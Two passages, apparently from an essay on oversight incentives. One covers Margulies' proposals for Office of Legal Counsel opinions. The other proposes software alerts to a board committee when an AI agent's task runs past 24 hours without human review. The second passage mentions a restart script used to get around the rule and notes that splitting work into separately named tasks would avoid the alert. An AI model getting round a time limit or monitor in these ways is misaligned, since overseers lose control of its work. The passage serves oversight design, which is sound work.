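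Margulies proposes two incentives of a different kind. In 2008 he suggested a safe harbour for legal opinions that the government discloses publicly, so lawyers would gain protection by exposing their reasoning. In 2012 he added a cap on how many OLC opinions could take an expansive view of presidential power. A President with only a few such opinions to use would have to save them for important cases. However, the cap would create a new dispute over interpretation, because someone would have to decide which opinions were expansive.

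A company can remove some of the discretion with software. For the 24-hour rule, its systems could alert a board committee whenever work on one task continued for more than a day without a recorded human check, even if the agent had restarted. The committee would then learn about the restart script without waiting for the project's lawyer to mention it. The engineers could still avoid the alert by splitting the work into separately named tasks, so an independent reviewer would need to examine a sample of the logs.
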